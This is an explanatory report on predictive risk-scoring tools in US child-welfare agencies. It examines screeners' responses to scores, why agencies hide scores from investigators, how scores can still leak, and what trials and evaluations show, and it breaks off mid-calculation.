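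The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that the errors were not random either, since other facts about the case partly predicted their size. The researchers therefore compared referrals with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of screening in were about 1.7 times as high as when it was correct. Once investigated, these families were also much more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened. They were apparently in more danger than the correct score implied, which would help to explain why screeners acted.

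Screeners may have coped less well with scores that were wrongly high. At that time, a removal score of 18 or more put a "mandatory" flag on the referral, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out. The 2020 version reports that screeners investigated 66 percent of all flagged referrals but only 57 percent of those that should not have had a flag, which suggests they recognised some of the mistakes.

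The 2022 version compares the wrongly flagged referrals with similar ones that had no flag. The odds of screening in were about 2.4 times as high for the wrongly flagged referrals, and those families were less likely to need services once an investigator had visited. The two comparisons are compatible, because screeners may have noticed that a wrongly flagged family was less worrying than other flagged families and still have investigated it more readily than they would have without the flag.

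Neither comparison is conclusive. The 2022 data contain only 41 wrongly flagged referrals, so the 57 percent rate has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, a range that includes 66 percent. The p-value for the effect of the flag was 0.02, above the researchers' preset threshold of 0.01. Also, because overriding the flag required a supervisor's approval, a screener who thought it was wrong might have sent an investigator anyway to avoid having to persuade the supervisor, which would be a response to the rule and not automation bias.

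The rule may also explain why decisions changed more in Allegheny than in Colorado. After the launch, the screen-in rate rose from 65 to 77 percent for referrals that qualified for a flag and fell from 61 to 49 percent for the others. In the main regression, the change was associated with the flag. Decisions did not become more strongly associated with the numeric score overall, though they may have among high scores.

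The researchers attribute the shift to the tool, partly because they found no similar change between 2015 and the first half of 2016. The 2020 version adds that the county's policies did not appear to have changed around the launch. But some of the shift could have come from two changes that Hornby Zeller Associates say came with the tool. Supervisors used to make the screening decisions, but now screeners made a recommendation for the supervisor to approve or change. Screeners also had to complete the new risk and safety ratings.

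*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites a study by Bushway and colleagues of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations for violent offences but discounted mistakenly harsh ones. Allegheny's screeners showed the opposite pattern, resisting scores that were too low and possibly giving in to flags that were too high. One possible explanation is that people check a number harder when following it could lead to the error they fear most. For a screener, that error is closing a referral on a child who is in danger. Both reversals in Douglas County also led towards an investigation.

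Overrides also kept the gap in investigation rates between Black children and others smaller than it would have been if the county had followed the scores. After the launch, screeners investigated 62 percent of referrals involving a Black child and 53 percent of the rest, a gap of 9 points, the same as before. If the county had investigated the referrals with the highest displayed scores and kept the total number of investigations the same, the gap would have been 15 points.

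Even so, at the same score and after the same adjustments, the odds of screening in were about 1.5 times as high if a Black child was involved. The overall racial gap was smaller than the tool's because Black children tended to have higher scores and screeners gave the score less weight. The records can't show whether screeners knew something about these families that the score left out or were biased.

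The screeners in this study could look up the original records, and many had learned to interpret them before the score was introduced. Other workers may lack these advantages. The researchers question whether people who start the job with a score already in use would do as well, and suggest that agencies may need to train them to use the other sources.

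## Why do agencies hide scores from investigators, and how well are they hidden?

A screener in Allegheny County who doubts a score can check it against the family's records, but the investigator who then visits the family never learns the score. The counties that withhold scores from investigators made that decision themselves. Ethicists who reviewed Allegheny's tool and an earlier one in New Zealand recommended limiting access to scores and training staff against confirmation bias, but none of them recommended keeping scores from investigators.

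### What the ethical reviews recommended

The New Zealand model that Dare reviewed in 2013 would have scored a child under two whenever the family's situation in the benefit system changed, even if nobody had referred the child. Its developers proposed offering intensive help to families in the top fifth of risk scores. About 63 percent of those families would have had no finding of maltreatment by the child's fifth birthday. Dare therefore wrote at length about the harm a high-risk label could do to people who had done nothing wrong.

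Dare recommended giving the information only to senior, experienced and carefully trained staff, and sharing it as narrowly as the programme allowed. Dare also advised agencies to consider how much detail those staff needed, and to treat high-risk families as much like other families as possible, at least outwardly. Dare proposed training against confirmation bias too, which makes sense only if professionals know about the label. In this programme, anyone who came to offer intensive help would know that the family's score was in the top two tenths, because the score was the reason for the contact.

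Dare thinks that knowing a family's score could bias workers or correct them. A worker who knew that a family was in the top tenth might more readily find evidence that it belonged there. Dare cites Browne's warning that professionals are more likely to regard a child's injury as deliberate if they know of a high-risk label. Workers might also assume that a child stayed safe only because they had stepped in, and would then take either harm or safety as proof that the label was right. But the score could also give them something more rigorous than their own ideas about what sort of people harm children.

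Dare and Gambrill (2017), in *Ethical Analysis*, reviewed the Allegheny tool before its launch. They said staff should see a score only if they had appropriate training and needed the information to further the goals of child protection. They also widened the training against confirmation bias to cover families with low scores as well as high ones. But they did not specify which jobs met the two conditions, and an investigator could argue that theirs met both. They wanted experienced professionals to judge how to respond when the tool identified a family as at risk, and suggested that mandatory home visits would let them do so. Here they seem to have had in mind a visitor who knew the score.

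Allegheny County's reply appears in its Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). The county promised to give the score only to trained workers with a direct need for it. In response to concerns about consent and privacy, it also said that only people who already used the underlying data in their decisions would see the score. It did not discuss confirmation bias or explain why investigators had no direct need for the score.

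By April 2019 the county had spelled out the rule. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), it allowed no exceptions, even for the courts. The county called this a conservative approach and thought it had been right, but it was already reconsidering, because too many high-risk families still went without services. It planned to look at four wider uses:

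- helping the manager who oversees investigations to decide how fast to respond and with how many staff
- choosing cases for quality reviews
- letting investigators' supervisors check that high-risk cases received enough care
- replacing the risk assessment that the state requires

Allegheny County wanted to weigh these uses against the danger of relying too much on one approach or reinforcing its own past behaviour. Five years later, its Department of Human Services still had the same rule.

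Douglas County relied on Dare and Gambrill's analysis instead of commissioning its own, but its own staff debated whether investigators should see the score. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe the case for showing it. If a high score had led a team to investigate a mild allegation, an investigator who couldn't see the score might not understand the reason for the visit. The team might have wanted to offer the family preventive services, and an investigator who looked only into the allegation would miss that opportunity. The county withheld the score because of concern about investigators' clinical judgement, but only "at this stage", which left room to reconsider.

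In the draft *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project*, the technology-policy researcher Veale (2019) assessed a different programme, a plan to offer voluntary help to new mothers whose babies had high predicted risk. Veale cited the older screening tool as an example of good practice because the county did not share its scores with investigators. Veale mainly worried about function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes nobody had approved. The county could drop its access rule at any time, so Veale recommended a public and binding pledge that outsiders could enforce.

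### Protecting the family from a prejudged visit

A high score is a forecast and may be wrong. Dare and Gambrill insisted that staff must not treat people with high scores as if they were already victims or perpetrators. Hiding the score from investigators prevents them from holding it against the family.

Dare and Gambrill also defended the tool by pointing to the home visit. They knew that the county's data contained racial disparities, with black children almost three times as likely as white children to have had some contact with child welfare. They compared this with predictive policing. If police stop young black men more often, they find more offences among them, and a model trained on those records leads police to stop even more young black men. Dare and Gambrill thought Allegheny's tool was different, because a high score leads to a visit intended to find out how much risk the family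 really poses. The county agreed that the investigation would help confirm or rule out a need for services.

That defence works only if the visit is a fair check. If the score influences what the investigator notices, the investigator may repeat the tool's mistakes instead of catching them. This would harm black families more. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that, up to the end of 2017, 47 percent of black children had scores of 15 or more, compared with 39 percent of white children. Dare and Gambrill's argument gives a reason to hide the score from investigators, though they did not draw that conclusion.

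The main problem with this argument is that investigators may not be neutral without a score. Dare and Gambrill point out that child protection workers already drew negative conclusions about poor families before any model existed, and they thought the tool might help workers avoid confirmation bias. If investigators would otherwise rely on the family's neighbourhood or the thickness of its file, hiding the score removes a possible corrective. The case for hiding it depends on whether the score would sway investigators more than the preconceptions it might replace.

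### Keeping the model testable

Agencies would have another reason to hide scores even if investigators treated every family fairly. Investigators gather much of the evidence that leads to a removal, so seeing a score may influence whether a child is removed, which is the outcome researchers use to test the model.

An extreme example shows how misleading this could be. A worthless model randomly gives 100 children a high score and another 100 a low score. In each group, 20 children are in enough danger to justify removal from home. If investigators can't see the scores, they remove 20 children in each group, and the model's AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

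Now suppose investigators see the scores and recommend removal more readily for high ones, so that 30 children leave home in the high group and only 10 in the low group. Researchers who pick one removed child and one child who stayed at home will find that the removed child has the higher score in 42 percent of such pairs and the same score in 47 percent. Counting each tie as half a success gives

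AUC = 0.42 + 0.47 / 2 ≈ 0.66

The model's scores still contain no information about the children, but they now seem to predict removal moderately well. If the developers used these cases to fit the next version, they would be treating investigators' reactions to the scores as facts about families.

A visible score can also make an accurate model seem inaccurate. If an investigator sees a score of 20 and arranges help that keeps the family together, the removal the model predicted never happens.

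Allegheny's developers faced a version of this problem before the tool existed. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) explains that they would ideally have studied what happened to children when nobody responded to a referral. Researchers who predict hospital readmissions can do something similar with patients who receive no care after discharge. But no agency could ethically leave endangered children alone for two years, and Allegheny had investigated half of the children in the data. The developers therefore predicted removal only for children whom screeners had screened in. This made the model less likely to just reproduce the screeners' habits, but investigators and courts still determined whether a child was removed.

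The county considers a child's removal reasonably independent of its own staff, because a judge orders it after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. This guards against weak cases, but a judge rules only on cases that reach court and relies partly on what investigators found, so a biased investigation could still affect the result.

The scores can also be tested against hospital records, which depend less on the agency. The developers matched about a quarter of the referred children to visits at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Physical assault was the reason for a visit for 3.14 percent of children whose highest score was 20, compared with 0.18 percent of those whose highest score was 1. For accidental falls, the figures were much closer, at 5.25 and 3.79 percent. If the model tracked only how agencies respond to families, there would be no obvious reason for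 its scores to be so much more strongly related to assaults than to falls.

But some of those injuries came before the score and may have led to the referral that produced it. When the developers used only scores from the two years before a hospital visit, the average was 15.0 for children who had been assaulted and 12.0 for those who had fallen, so the difference remained but looked less dramatic.

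Allegheny County has used the access rule to defend its evaluation. After the launch, a larger share of the children whom screeners sent to investigators either had a case opened or, if not, were the subject of another referral within 60 days. In its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the county's Department of Human Services argues that this reflects a real change in which families screeners chose, because investigators could not see the score. If investigators had known the scores, they might have opened more cases because the scores alarmed them. The rule makes that explanation less likely, but only if investigators could not guess the scores, and it can't exclude other changes over the same period.

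Even a score perfectly hidden from investigators could still influence their cases, because screeners see it and their decisions affect which families are investigated. In Allegheny's historical data, 6 percent of screened-out children entered foster care within two years, but an investigation could have made removal more likely or prevented it. Researchers who test the model on later removals also have to allow for this effect.

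### Allegheny's default screen-in rule

An investigator's clearest clue to a hidden score is that the agency decided to investigate. The clue is stronger in Allegheny than in the Colorado counties because Allegheny ties that decision more closely to the score.

In the first version of its tool, used until November 2018, the county set the threshold for the "mandatory" label to catch as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injuries from abuse. It recorded and reviewed the cases in which supervisors overruled the label.

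The second version replaced "mandatory" with the high-risk protocol, which defaults to an investigation unless a supervisor justifies a different decision in writing. The low-risk protocol, which defaults to screening out, was narrower at first. In April 2019, it applied only when the score was below 11 and every child was at least 12.

The county calls these defaults nudges. It worried that the score might influence decisions too much, so it left supervisors free to disagree. It found that the nudges had brought decisions only slightly closer to the model. Many of the high-risk referrals that supervisors screened out concerned older children with long histories, and the new allegations did not seem like abuse or neglect to the screening staff.

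The county's figures for the first version indicate how much an investigation revealed about a referral's score. Screeners investigated 41.4 percent of all referrals. Dividing each label's investigation rate by 41.4 percent shows how much more or less common the label was among investigated referrals than among all referrals.

| Label on the referral | Investigated | Frequency among investigations, relative to referrals |
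|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" | 61 percent | 1.5 times |
| High | 47 percent | 1.1 times |
| Medium | 42 percent | about the same |
| Low | 31 percent | 0.7 times |
| No score | 23 percent | 0.6 times |

An investigator could therefore guess that a new case was more likely than the average referral to have the top label. Part of this connection existed before the tool, because screeners already tended to investigate the families that would have scored high.

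### What an investigation reveals about the score

With a stricter rule, the investigator would learn more about a family's score from being assigned the case. But suppose an agency receives 1,000 referrals, 50 of which (5 percent) score 20, and it investigates 30 percent of all referrals regardless of score. Of the 300 families it visits, 15 score 20. That is still 5 percent, so the investigator learns nothing about the score from the assignment. Larimer comes close to this case because its teams investigated about the same share of families at every score.

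If the agency must investigate every family that scores 20 and continues to investigate 30 percent of the rest, it visits all 50 of the high-scoring families and 285 of the other 950. The share of visits to families that score 20 is then

50 / (50 + 285) ≈ 15 percent

The share of the investigator's cases that score 20 has tripled, but most of the cases still have lower scores. Overrides weaken the clue. If supervisors let only 61 percent of the families that score 20 go forward, as with Allegheny's "mandatory" label, the share would be about 10 percent.

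Even under the strict rule, an investigator learns far less about the chance of removal from being assigned a case than from seeing its score. In Larimer, a score of 20 means a 48 percent chance of removal. If the chance averages 10 percent across all other scores, these figures imply that an investigator who learned nothing from the assignment should expect removal in about 12 percent of cases. Under the strict rule, that rises to about 16 percent.

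Veale argues that nobody who handled a case after screening in Allegheny could tell whether a child was screened in because of a high score or for some other reason. Investigators can't be certain about a particular child, but they can combine the fact that the case was assigned to them with what they know about it to guess whether the score was the reason.

The allegation is the most useful additional clue. Suppose that screeners normally investigate only 10 percent of mild allegations but must still investigate every family that scores 20. If 5 percent of the families with mild allegations score 20, the share among the investigated ones is

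0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 34 percent

An investigator assigned to one of these families should now put the chance of removal at about 23 percent, almost twice the original figure. The investigator learns much less from being assigned a serious allegation, because screeners would probably have sent it for investigation anyway.

Douglas County's staff worried about this same situation when they considered giving investigators the score. They feared that an investigator would not understand why a team had sent them out on a mild allegation. An investigator who did understand would have guessed that the score was high. But Douglas has no rule that forces an investigation, so that guess would be less certain there.

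An investigator who works out the odds of a high score correctly has only learned something true about the average case, so guessing is not in itself a bias. The greater danger is that investigators will overestimate how much they can infer about a family's score from being sent to investigate. An investigator who believes that the computer chooses the families might expect a high score on every visit, even in a county where the screeners barely follow the scores.

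### Other ways for the score to get out

Some investigators may know the score because they helped screen the family. Douglas County's screening teams change daily and draw on about 30 frontline workers and 10 supervisors and managers. Each team includes at least two caseworkers, who see the score by the end of the discussion if the team has access to it. If the county assigned investigations at random among the 30 workers, a family would get an investigator from its own screening team about 7 percent of the time (2 / 30). The county said only that it would try to avoid this.

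In Larimer, about 170 workers took part in screening during the trial, and Grimon and Mills estimate that the usual team has about five. If any of the 170 could be assigned the investigation, the same calculation gives about 3 percent. Allegheny is less exposed to this problem because it has a dedicated screening staff, with 23 positions in April 2019.

Keeping a worker off one case doesn't remove what they have learned from other cases. An investigator in Douglas who regularly sits on screening teams might learn to predict scores as well as the screener Pat Gordon did in Allegheny, or might start to judge families as the model does, like Green and Chen's participants. Supervisors could also pass on a score without mentioning it, by telling an investigator to take particular care with a family.

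Investigators might also learn scores from written notes. Larimer's teams type their notes in a shared document that also lists further steps for following up on the referral. A note that a family "scored 19" would give an investigator the score that the access rule was meant to hide. Less obvious hints seem rare, since the topics in the notes gave little indication of whether a team could see a score. But Grimon and Mills did not test whether the notes revealed how high the score was.

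Investigators could also learn about scores from Allegheny's overrides. If the written justification for screening out a high-risk family went into its case file, an investigator who visited after a later referral could learn that the family had once scored above 17. A recorded override of the low-risk protocol would likewise reveal that the score had been low. The county could prevent this by keeping the reasons for overrides in a part of the system that investigators can't open.

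The family's history is harder to hide. Larimer's model uses records that workers can already see, and 70 percent of the children in the trial had earlier contact with the agency. An investigator can guess that the score is high from a dozen old referrals, or low from an empty file. Hiding the score removes its apparent precision and authority, but investigators can still see most of the information used to calculate it.

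Veale points out that Allegheny's models always give the same result for the same data, so anyone with a copy of the model and a family's record could recalculate a deleted score. The agency has a copy of the model, although ordinary investigators do not. Allegheny also keeps the scores from its screening tool for quality checks and research. Secrecy therefore depends on the county's access controls and its willingness to keep enforcing them.

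### How the programmes compare

In the programme for new mothers, the service a family receives can reveal its score. Under the plan that Veale reviewed, families with scores from 15 to 20 could receive targeted help, and those with a score of 20 could receive a service that the others could not. If each score covers an equal share of families, a worker who knows only that a family is in the programme can infer a one in six chance that its score is 20, compared with one in twenty for any family. A worker who delivers the extra service knows that the score is 20.

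Neighbours who understood the rules could also infer something about a family's score from its place in the programme, and Veale feared that some families would refuse help to avoid the stigma. The draft therefore recommends also admitting families on the judgement of health workers. That would make being in the programme a less reliable clue to a family's score, because some families would be there for other reasons.

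The programmes differ in what a high score leads to and in why their designers or reviewers wanted to limit access:

| Programme | What a high score leads to | Who can know the score | Main reasons for limiting access |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand proposal | Offer of intensive help | Senior, trained staff, under Dare's recommendations | Stigma |
| Allegheny screening tool | Default to an investigation | Call screeners and supervisors | Privacy, stigma and general caution |
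| Douglas County | Possible change to the team's decision | Screening teams and supervisors | Investigators' clinical judgement |
| Allegheny programme for new mothers | Offer of voluntary help | Staff who draw up the lists of families | Stigma and function creep, in Veale's view |

Only Douglas County gave investigators' judgement as its main reason for hiding the score from them. Allegheny warned about confirmation bias in 2019, but it was describing the training of its call screeners.

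An investigation would reveal less about a family's score if the agency also investigated some families chosen at random. Neither Allegheny nor the Colorado counties describe doing this. The Colorado trials randomised only whether teams could see a score, not which families they investigated. The programme for new mothers planned to withhold targeted help from 110 high-scoring babies a year, chosen at random, so that researchers could compare them with 240 who were offered it. A family's absence from the programme would then be a less reliable sign of a low score.

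Random investigations would be hard to justify in child protection. In the example with the strict rule, the agency already visits every family that scores 20, so any extra visits would go to families with lower scores. To halve the share of its visits that go to families scoring 20, from 15 to 7.5 percent, the agency would have to double its investigations from 335 to 670. All 335 extra visits would go to families that screeners had decided not to investigate, and Allegheny's developers acknowledge that an investigation can harm a family.

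## Does hiding the score keep investigators' findings independent?

No published trial appears to have randomly shown risk scores to some investigators, hidden them from others and compared their findings. Agencies that hide scores therefore rely on indirect evidence. Most of it comes from places where no investigator was supposed to see a score, so it can't show what would change if investigators saw the scores.

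An investigator's findings are independent of the score if the family would get the same findings whatever number the computer had produced. The findings can still be correlated with the score, because investigators read many of the same records that the model uses. Suppose an investigator's rating combines the family's recorded history, *H*, with what the visit reveals, *V*:

rating = *w* × *H* + (1 − *w*) × *V*

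If the score depends only on *H*, and *H* and *V* are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the rating and the score is

*w* / √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²)

An investigator who gives the history and the visit equal weight will produce ratings that correlate at 0.71 with scores they have never seen. If the history has a weight of only 0.2, the correlation is 0.24. Hiding the score can stop the number itself from influencing the investigator, but when the investigator agrees with the score, the agency has still partly counted the same history twice.

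### Injuries found in Larimer County

Grimon and Mills compared how often investigators in the Larimer trial recorded an injury that had happened before the investigation. Investigators recorded one for 6 percent of the children they investigated when screeners had no scores and about 11 percent when screeners had them, a difference of 5.1 percentage points with a margin of error of about 4 points. If the 1,065 children in this comparison were evenly split, investigators recorded injuries for about 32 children when screeners had no scores and 59 when they did.

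Grimon and Mills reason that, because investigators did not know the scores, the screening teams must have sent them to children who were more likely to be hurt. The hospital records, which investigators had no part in writing, also suggest that teams with scores were better at choosing which children to investigate.

But this explanation assumes that hiding the score worked. The increase could have two sources:

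increase in injuries found = effect of visiting different children + effect of investigating differently

Grimon and Mills assume that none of the effect came from investigators working differently, because investigators did not have the score. But if some investigators had learned the score and searched harder, the total effect could have looked the same. The result therefore can't show whether hiding the score protected their judgement.

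Selection would also have to improve a lot to explain the whole increase. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 referred children have an injury that an investigator could find, and teams investigate 300. If they choose without regard to injuries, they reach 18 of the 60, which gives the 6 percent rate seen without scores. For the rate to be 11 percent, they would have to reach 33 of the 60. That is possible, but the margin of error also allows a much smaller improvement.

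Investigators who didn't know the score might still have searched differently because of it, since teams that saw scores mentioned siblings slightly more often in their notes. An investigator who read those notes might have checked a brother or sister they would otherwise have overlooked.

The injury measure is broad and may leave room for judgement, since only about a fifth of the injuries were bruises, burns, cuts, fractures or similar wounds. Grimon and Mills describe it as available for every investigated child, but teams screened in 1,415 of the trial's children, and about a quarter of them are missing from the comparison.

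A more direct test would be whether findings followed the score more closely when screeners had seen it. If scores had reached investigators and biased them, the investigators should have substantiated more allegations against high-scoring families and fewer against low-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills checked whether access to the tool changed the link between the score and several agency decisions, including substantiation. The only change they report is in prevention cases, which workers opened more often for low-scoring children and less often for high-scoring ones.

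This is the trial's best evidence that investigators did not learn the scores, or at least did not act on them. It is weak, because most of the children in the analysis were not investigated at that point. The agency can substantiate allegations only in its formal, high-risk investigations, so a bias could show up in even fewer cases.

Investigators' own risk ratings might be a more sensitive measure, since the agency requires them in every investigation. The paper's appendix plots these ratings against the score, but only for the control group. In that group, the ratings rise with the score even though nobody had seen it, so the plot shows how much agreement to expect from shared records and real differences between families. A steeper rise in the treatment group would have suggested that scores had leaked, although better screening could also have changed the slope.

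### The Allegheny evaluations

Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate every referral that alleges abuse as state law defines it. Allegheny's screeners have a choice only about general referrals, which cover problems such as neglect, truancy and parents' substance use. These made up 79 percent of the county's referrals in 2017.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared general referrals from before and after the county introduced its tool. They had data on about 31,000 children from January 2015 to July 2016 and about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. One of their methods was an interrupted time series, which checks whether an outcome jumped or changed direction at the launch. In its usual form, the model is

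outcome = *a* + *b* × time + *c* × after launch + *d* × time since launch

where *c* is the jump and *d* is the change in the trend.

This evaluation is the source of the county's finding that a larger share of investigations led to further action or, if not, to a new report within 60 days. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince count the screening decision as accurate in either case. Accuracy rose at first, then fell partway back, and the improvement faded faster for Black children.

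The result depends on the access rule, because investigators who knew the scores might have acted more readily on high ones. New reports from teachers or neighbours are less prone to this problem, but the accuracy measure combines them with investigators' decisions. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, also set out to judge the tool partly by how often investigations led to further action.

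The county also changed other rules when it introduced the tool. Previously, any household with a child under 7 needed a home check before staff could screen out the referral. The county lowered this to under 4, so some families with children aged 4 to 6 may have gone straight to a full investigation instead. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the evaluation's methods as strong but less robust than a randomised trial.

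Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, asked whether the tool changed the gap between Black and white children. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county. The study covers more than 100,000 referrals from 2010 to 2020, including both the screening decisions and what happened afterwards.

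The researchers first compared the racial gap in general referrals before and after the launch. They then used abuse referrals as a control group, because the county investigates all of them and the tool therefore can't change which ones investigators receive:

effect on the gap = change in the gap for general referrals − change in the gap for abuse referrals

This removes any trend that affected the gap equally in general and abuse referrals. Both methods gave similar results for investigated general referrals.

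| Outcome of the investigation | Racial gap before the tool | Change, before-and-after comparison | Change, using abuse referrals as a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency opened a case | 5.9 points | −5.2 points | −5.6 points |
| Child left home within three months | 3.9 points | −3.1 points | about −3 points |

Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that these changes must come from a different mix of families reaching investigators, because investigators do not see the score. They add that screeners work in a central office and investigators in regional ones, so the two groups have little chance to talk. Like Grimon and Mills, they use the access rule to interpret the result but do not test the rule.

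The gap narrowed mainly because investigators opened more cases for white families. The paper describes an overall rise of 8.8 points in case openings, but its equation has a separate term for Black children after the launch, so the 8.8 points apply only to white children. For Black children the rise was 3.6 points (8.8 − 5.2). This fits the screening results, where the tool seems to have raised investigation rates most for high-risk referrals involving white children.

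A rough calculation suggests that selection may not explain all of the increase. Suppose investigators open a case for 60 percent of high-risk families and 30 percent of the rest. The high-risk share of investigated families would then have to grow by about 29 points to raise the overall rate of case openings by 8.8 points. In the records behind *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the screen-in rate rose by 12 points for referrals that qualified for a "mandatory" flag and fell by 12 points for the others. If a quarter of all referrals qualified, their share of investigations would have grown by only about 8 points, which would raise the rate of case openings by about 2.5 points.

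The rest of the increase need not come from investigators' knowledge of scores. Screeners may have chosen better within each group, and the 60 and 30 percent rates are invented. The equation also has a separate term for each calendar year, so the 8.8 points depend heavily on differences within 2016 between the months before and after the launch, when other screening rules were also changing. Still, investigators who guessed that more of their general referrals now had high scores could have opened cases more readily, which would have produced much the same data.

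Abuse referrals offer a way to check, because the software scores them too but the county investigates them all regardless. If investigators had begun to learn scores or to judge families as the model does, their decisions on abuse referrals should have followed the scores more closely after August 2016. Better screening could not explain such a change. Rittenhouse and colleagues have the recalculated scores needed for this test.

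They do report that the racial gap in case openings looked stable for abuse referrals, which makes a general change in how investigators treated Black and white families less likely. But a stable racial gap doesn't show that the link between decisions and scores stayed the same. It also doesn't rule out investigators guessing the score, because they can infer something about it only when the screeners had a choice.

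### Agencies that use scores after screening

Los Angeles County directs supervision during investigations with a model that scores every new investigation from 1 to 10. According to Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2022), in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, supervisors receive an alert about the highest-risk investigations and can open a report that summarises the family's history. In the developers' test data, 57 percent of the children in the top tenth entered foster care within two years, compared with 8 percent of the others.

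The alert, called Enhanced Support, applies when the score is 10 and the referral involves a child aged 10 or younger. In an addendum to *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2026) report that near-fatal and fatal incidents were 23 percent less common after these investigations in three pilot offices than after similar investigations in other offices. The difference was statistically significant. Staff in the pilot offices also made more contacts and consulted more people who knew the family.

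Those extra contacts suggest that a score can change how an investigation proceeds even if the investigator never sees it, because the supervisor asks for more work. The additional checks may protect children, but they also give investigators more chances to find a problem. The pilot's published results do not compare how often investigators substantiated allegations. Los Angeles County DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety*, a press release on the pilot, reports no race-based increase in foster-care placements.

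In July 2025, Los Angeles began using low scores too. Three offices review investigations that score from 1 to 5, have a five-day response time and meet several other conditions, such as having no allegation of physical or sexual abuse. Staff can close these referrals without a full investigation. Over five months, the software flagged 378 of 2,005 investigations.

If staff decide to continue, the investigator may well know that the model rated the family low-risk. In the Torrance office, the same worker does both the review and the investigation. In Palmdale and Santa Clarita, the assigned investigator can read the review notes. An investigator who knows the score was low could anchor on it and overlook a real danger.

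Staff seem to catch at least some misleading flags. Interviewees at all three offices said the software sometimes flagged neglect referrals whose written account clearly called for an investigation. It usually did so because the family had little recorded history. But the interviews do not show how carefully investigators looked after deciding to visit a flagged family. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues describe a three-month monitoring period that was due to start in May 2026.

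The timing of the alerts could provide some evidence. The alert arrives the day after the referral, by which time some investigators have already contacted the family. Researchers could compare what investigators wrote about first visits made before the alert with what they wrote about first visits made after it. The families would not be randomly split between the two groups, though, since investigators probably hurry to the families that worry them most.

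The Northampton trial comes closest to the missing experiment because it randomised access to scores and followed decisions beyond screening. Baron and colleagues found that giving supervisors the score increased foster-care placements among the children at highest risk. Supervisors might have sent investigators to more of these children or treated the same findings more seriously, and the increase alone does not show which.

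An earlier description of the county's system suggests that selection could matter. According to *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports*, a LehighValleyNews.com article, the first screener did not see the score. A supervisor checked it only when the screener wanted to close a report, and did not have to read the file if the score was 8 or lower. The county planned to give the tool a larger role if its trial run went well, so the randomised trial may have used a different arrangement.

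Other agencies have used predictions to select cases for extra attention after screening, with less encouraging results. Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks*, a self-published investigation, cites a 2022 statewide evaluation of Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool that the non-profit Eckerd sold to child welfare agencies. The evaluation found no evidence that the tool reduced later severe maltreatment. This does not show whether seeing the predictions biased workers, because their judgements can change without affecting children's safety.

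Illinois bought the same tool and later abandoned it. The software had shown staff a 100 percent chance of death or serious injury for 369 children under nine. A worker who took that figure literally could not lower it after a reassuring visit, because a probability of 100 percent means infinite odds, which new evidence cannot reduce.

A comparison of 121 counties in eight states found that investigators confirmed maltreatment about 1 percent less often after agencies adopted predictive models for use during investigations. The drop was concentrated among children at relatively low risk. This could mean that investigators trusted low scores too much, or that they used the scores to correct unwarranted suspicions.

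Some agencies may also be changing whether they hide scores or share them. Safe and Stable Futures, an organisation that promotes predictive models, lists Idaho among the places that use scores to supervise investigations. It also says that Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer counties in Colorado have used models in later stages, including assessments and in-home services. Douglas and Larimer may therefore no longer limit scores to screening as they did during their trials.

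### Why comparing agencies is not enough

Substantiation rates in agencies that hide scores are hard to compare with rates in agencies that share them, because the rates depend on which families each agency investigates as well as on how investigators judge them. Suppose two agencies each receive 1,000 referrals, 100 of which involve maltreatment. One hides scores, investigates 500 families and substantiates all 100 cases, a rate of 20 percent. The other shares scores, investigates 400 families and also substantiates all 100 cases, a rate of 25 percent. Sharing scores seems to have raised the rate, even though investigators in both agencies judged every family correctly.

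Agencies also introduce scores together with other changes. In Los Angeles, a flagged family gets a more attentive supervisor, who receives a summary of the family's history. An agency that showed investigators the score and changed nothing else might see different results. States also set different standards of proof for substantiation, and agencies that choose to share scores may already have had more confidence in their investigators.

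Comparing offices within one county avoids only some of these problems. The Los Angeles pilot had only three offices, so a new manager or a staffing change at one of them could have affected the results. The county has since extended the system to 16 more offices. The last was due to start in late summer 2026, which would leave no office for comparison.

The table grades the evidence on two separate questions, because keeping scores completely secret would gain an agency nothing if seeing them would not have biased investigators.

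| Evidence | Does seeing a score change investigators' findings? | Does hiding the score keep it from influencing them? |
|---|---|---|
| Larimer trial | No evidence | Weak support |
| Allegheny evaluations | No evidence | Assumed, not tested |
| Northampton trial | Indirect evidence, from placements | No evidence |
| Los Angeles pilot | Indirect evidence, from extra contacts | No evidence |
| Comparison of 121 counties | Weak evidence of a small effect | No evidence |

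### The missing trial

A trial of investigators should randomise access to the score after the screening decision. Both groups would then receive the same kinds of families, so better selection by screeners could not explain a difference in the investigators' findings. Randomising before screening, as in Larimer, mixes the score's effect on screeners with its effect on investigators.

The number of families needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose investigators who can't see scores substantiate 20 percent of cases, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 25 percent. For an 80 percent chance of finding it at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs

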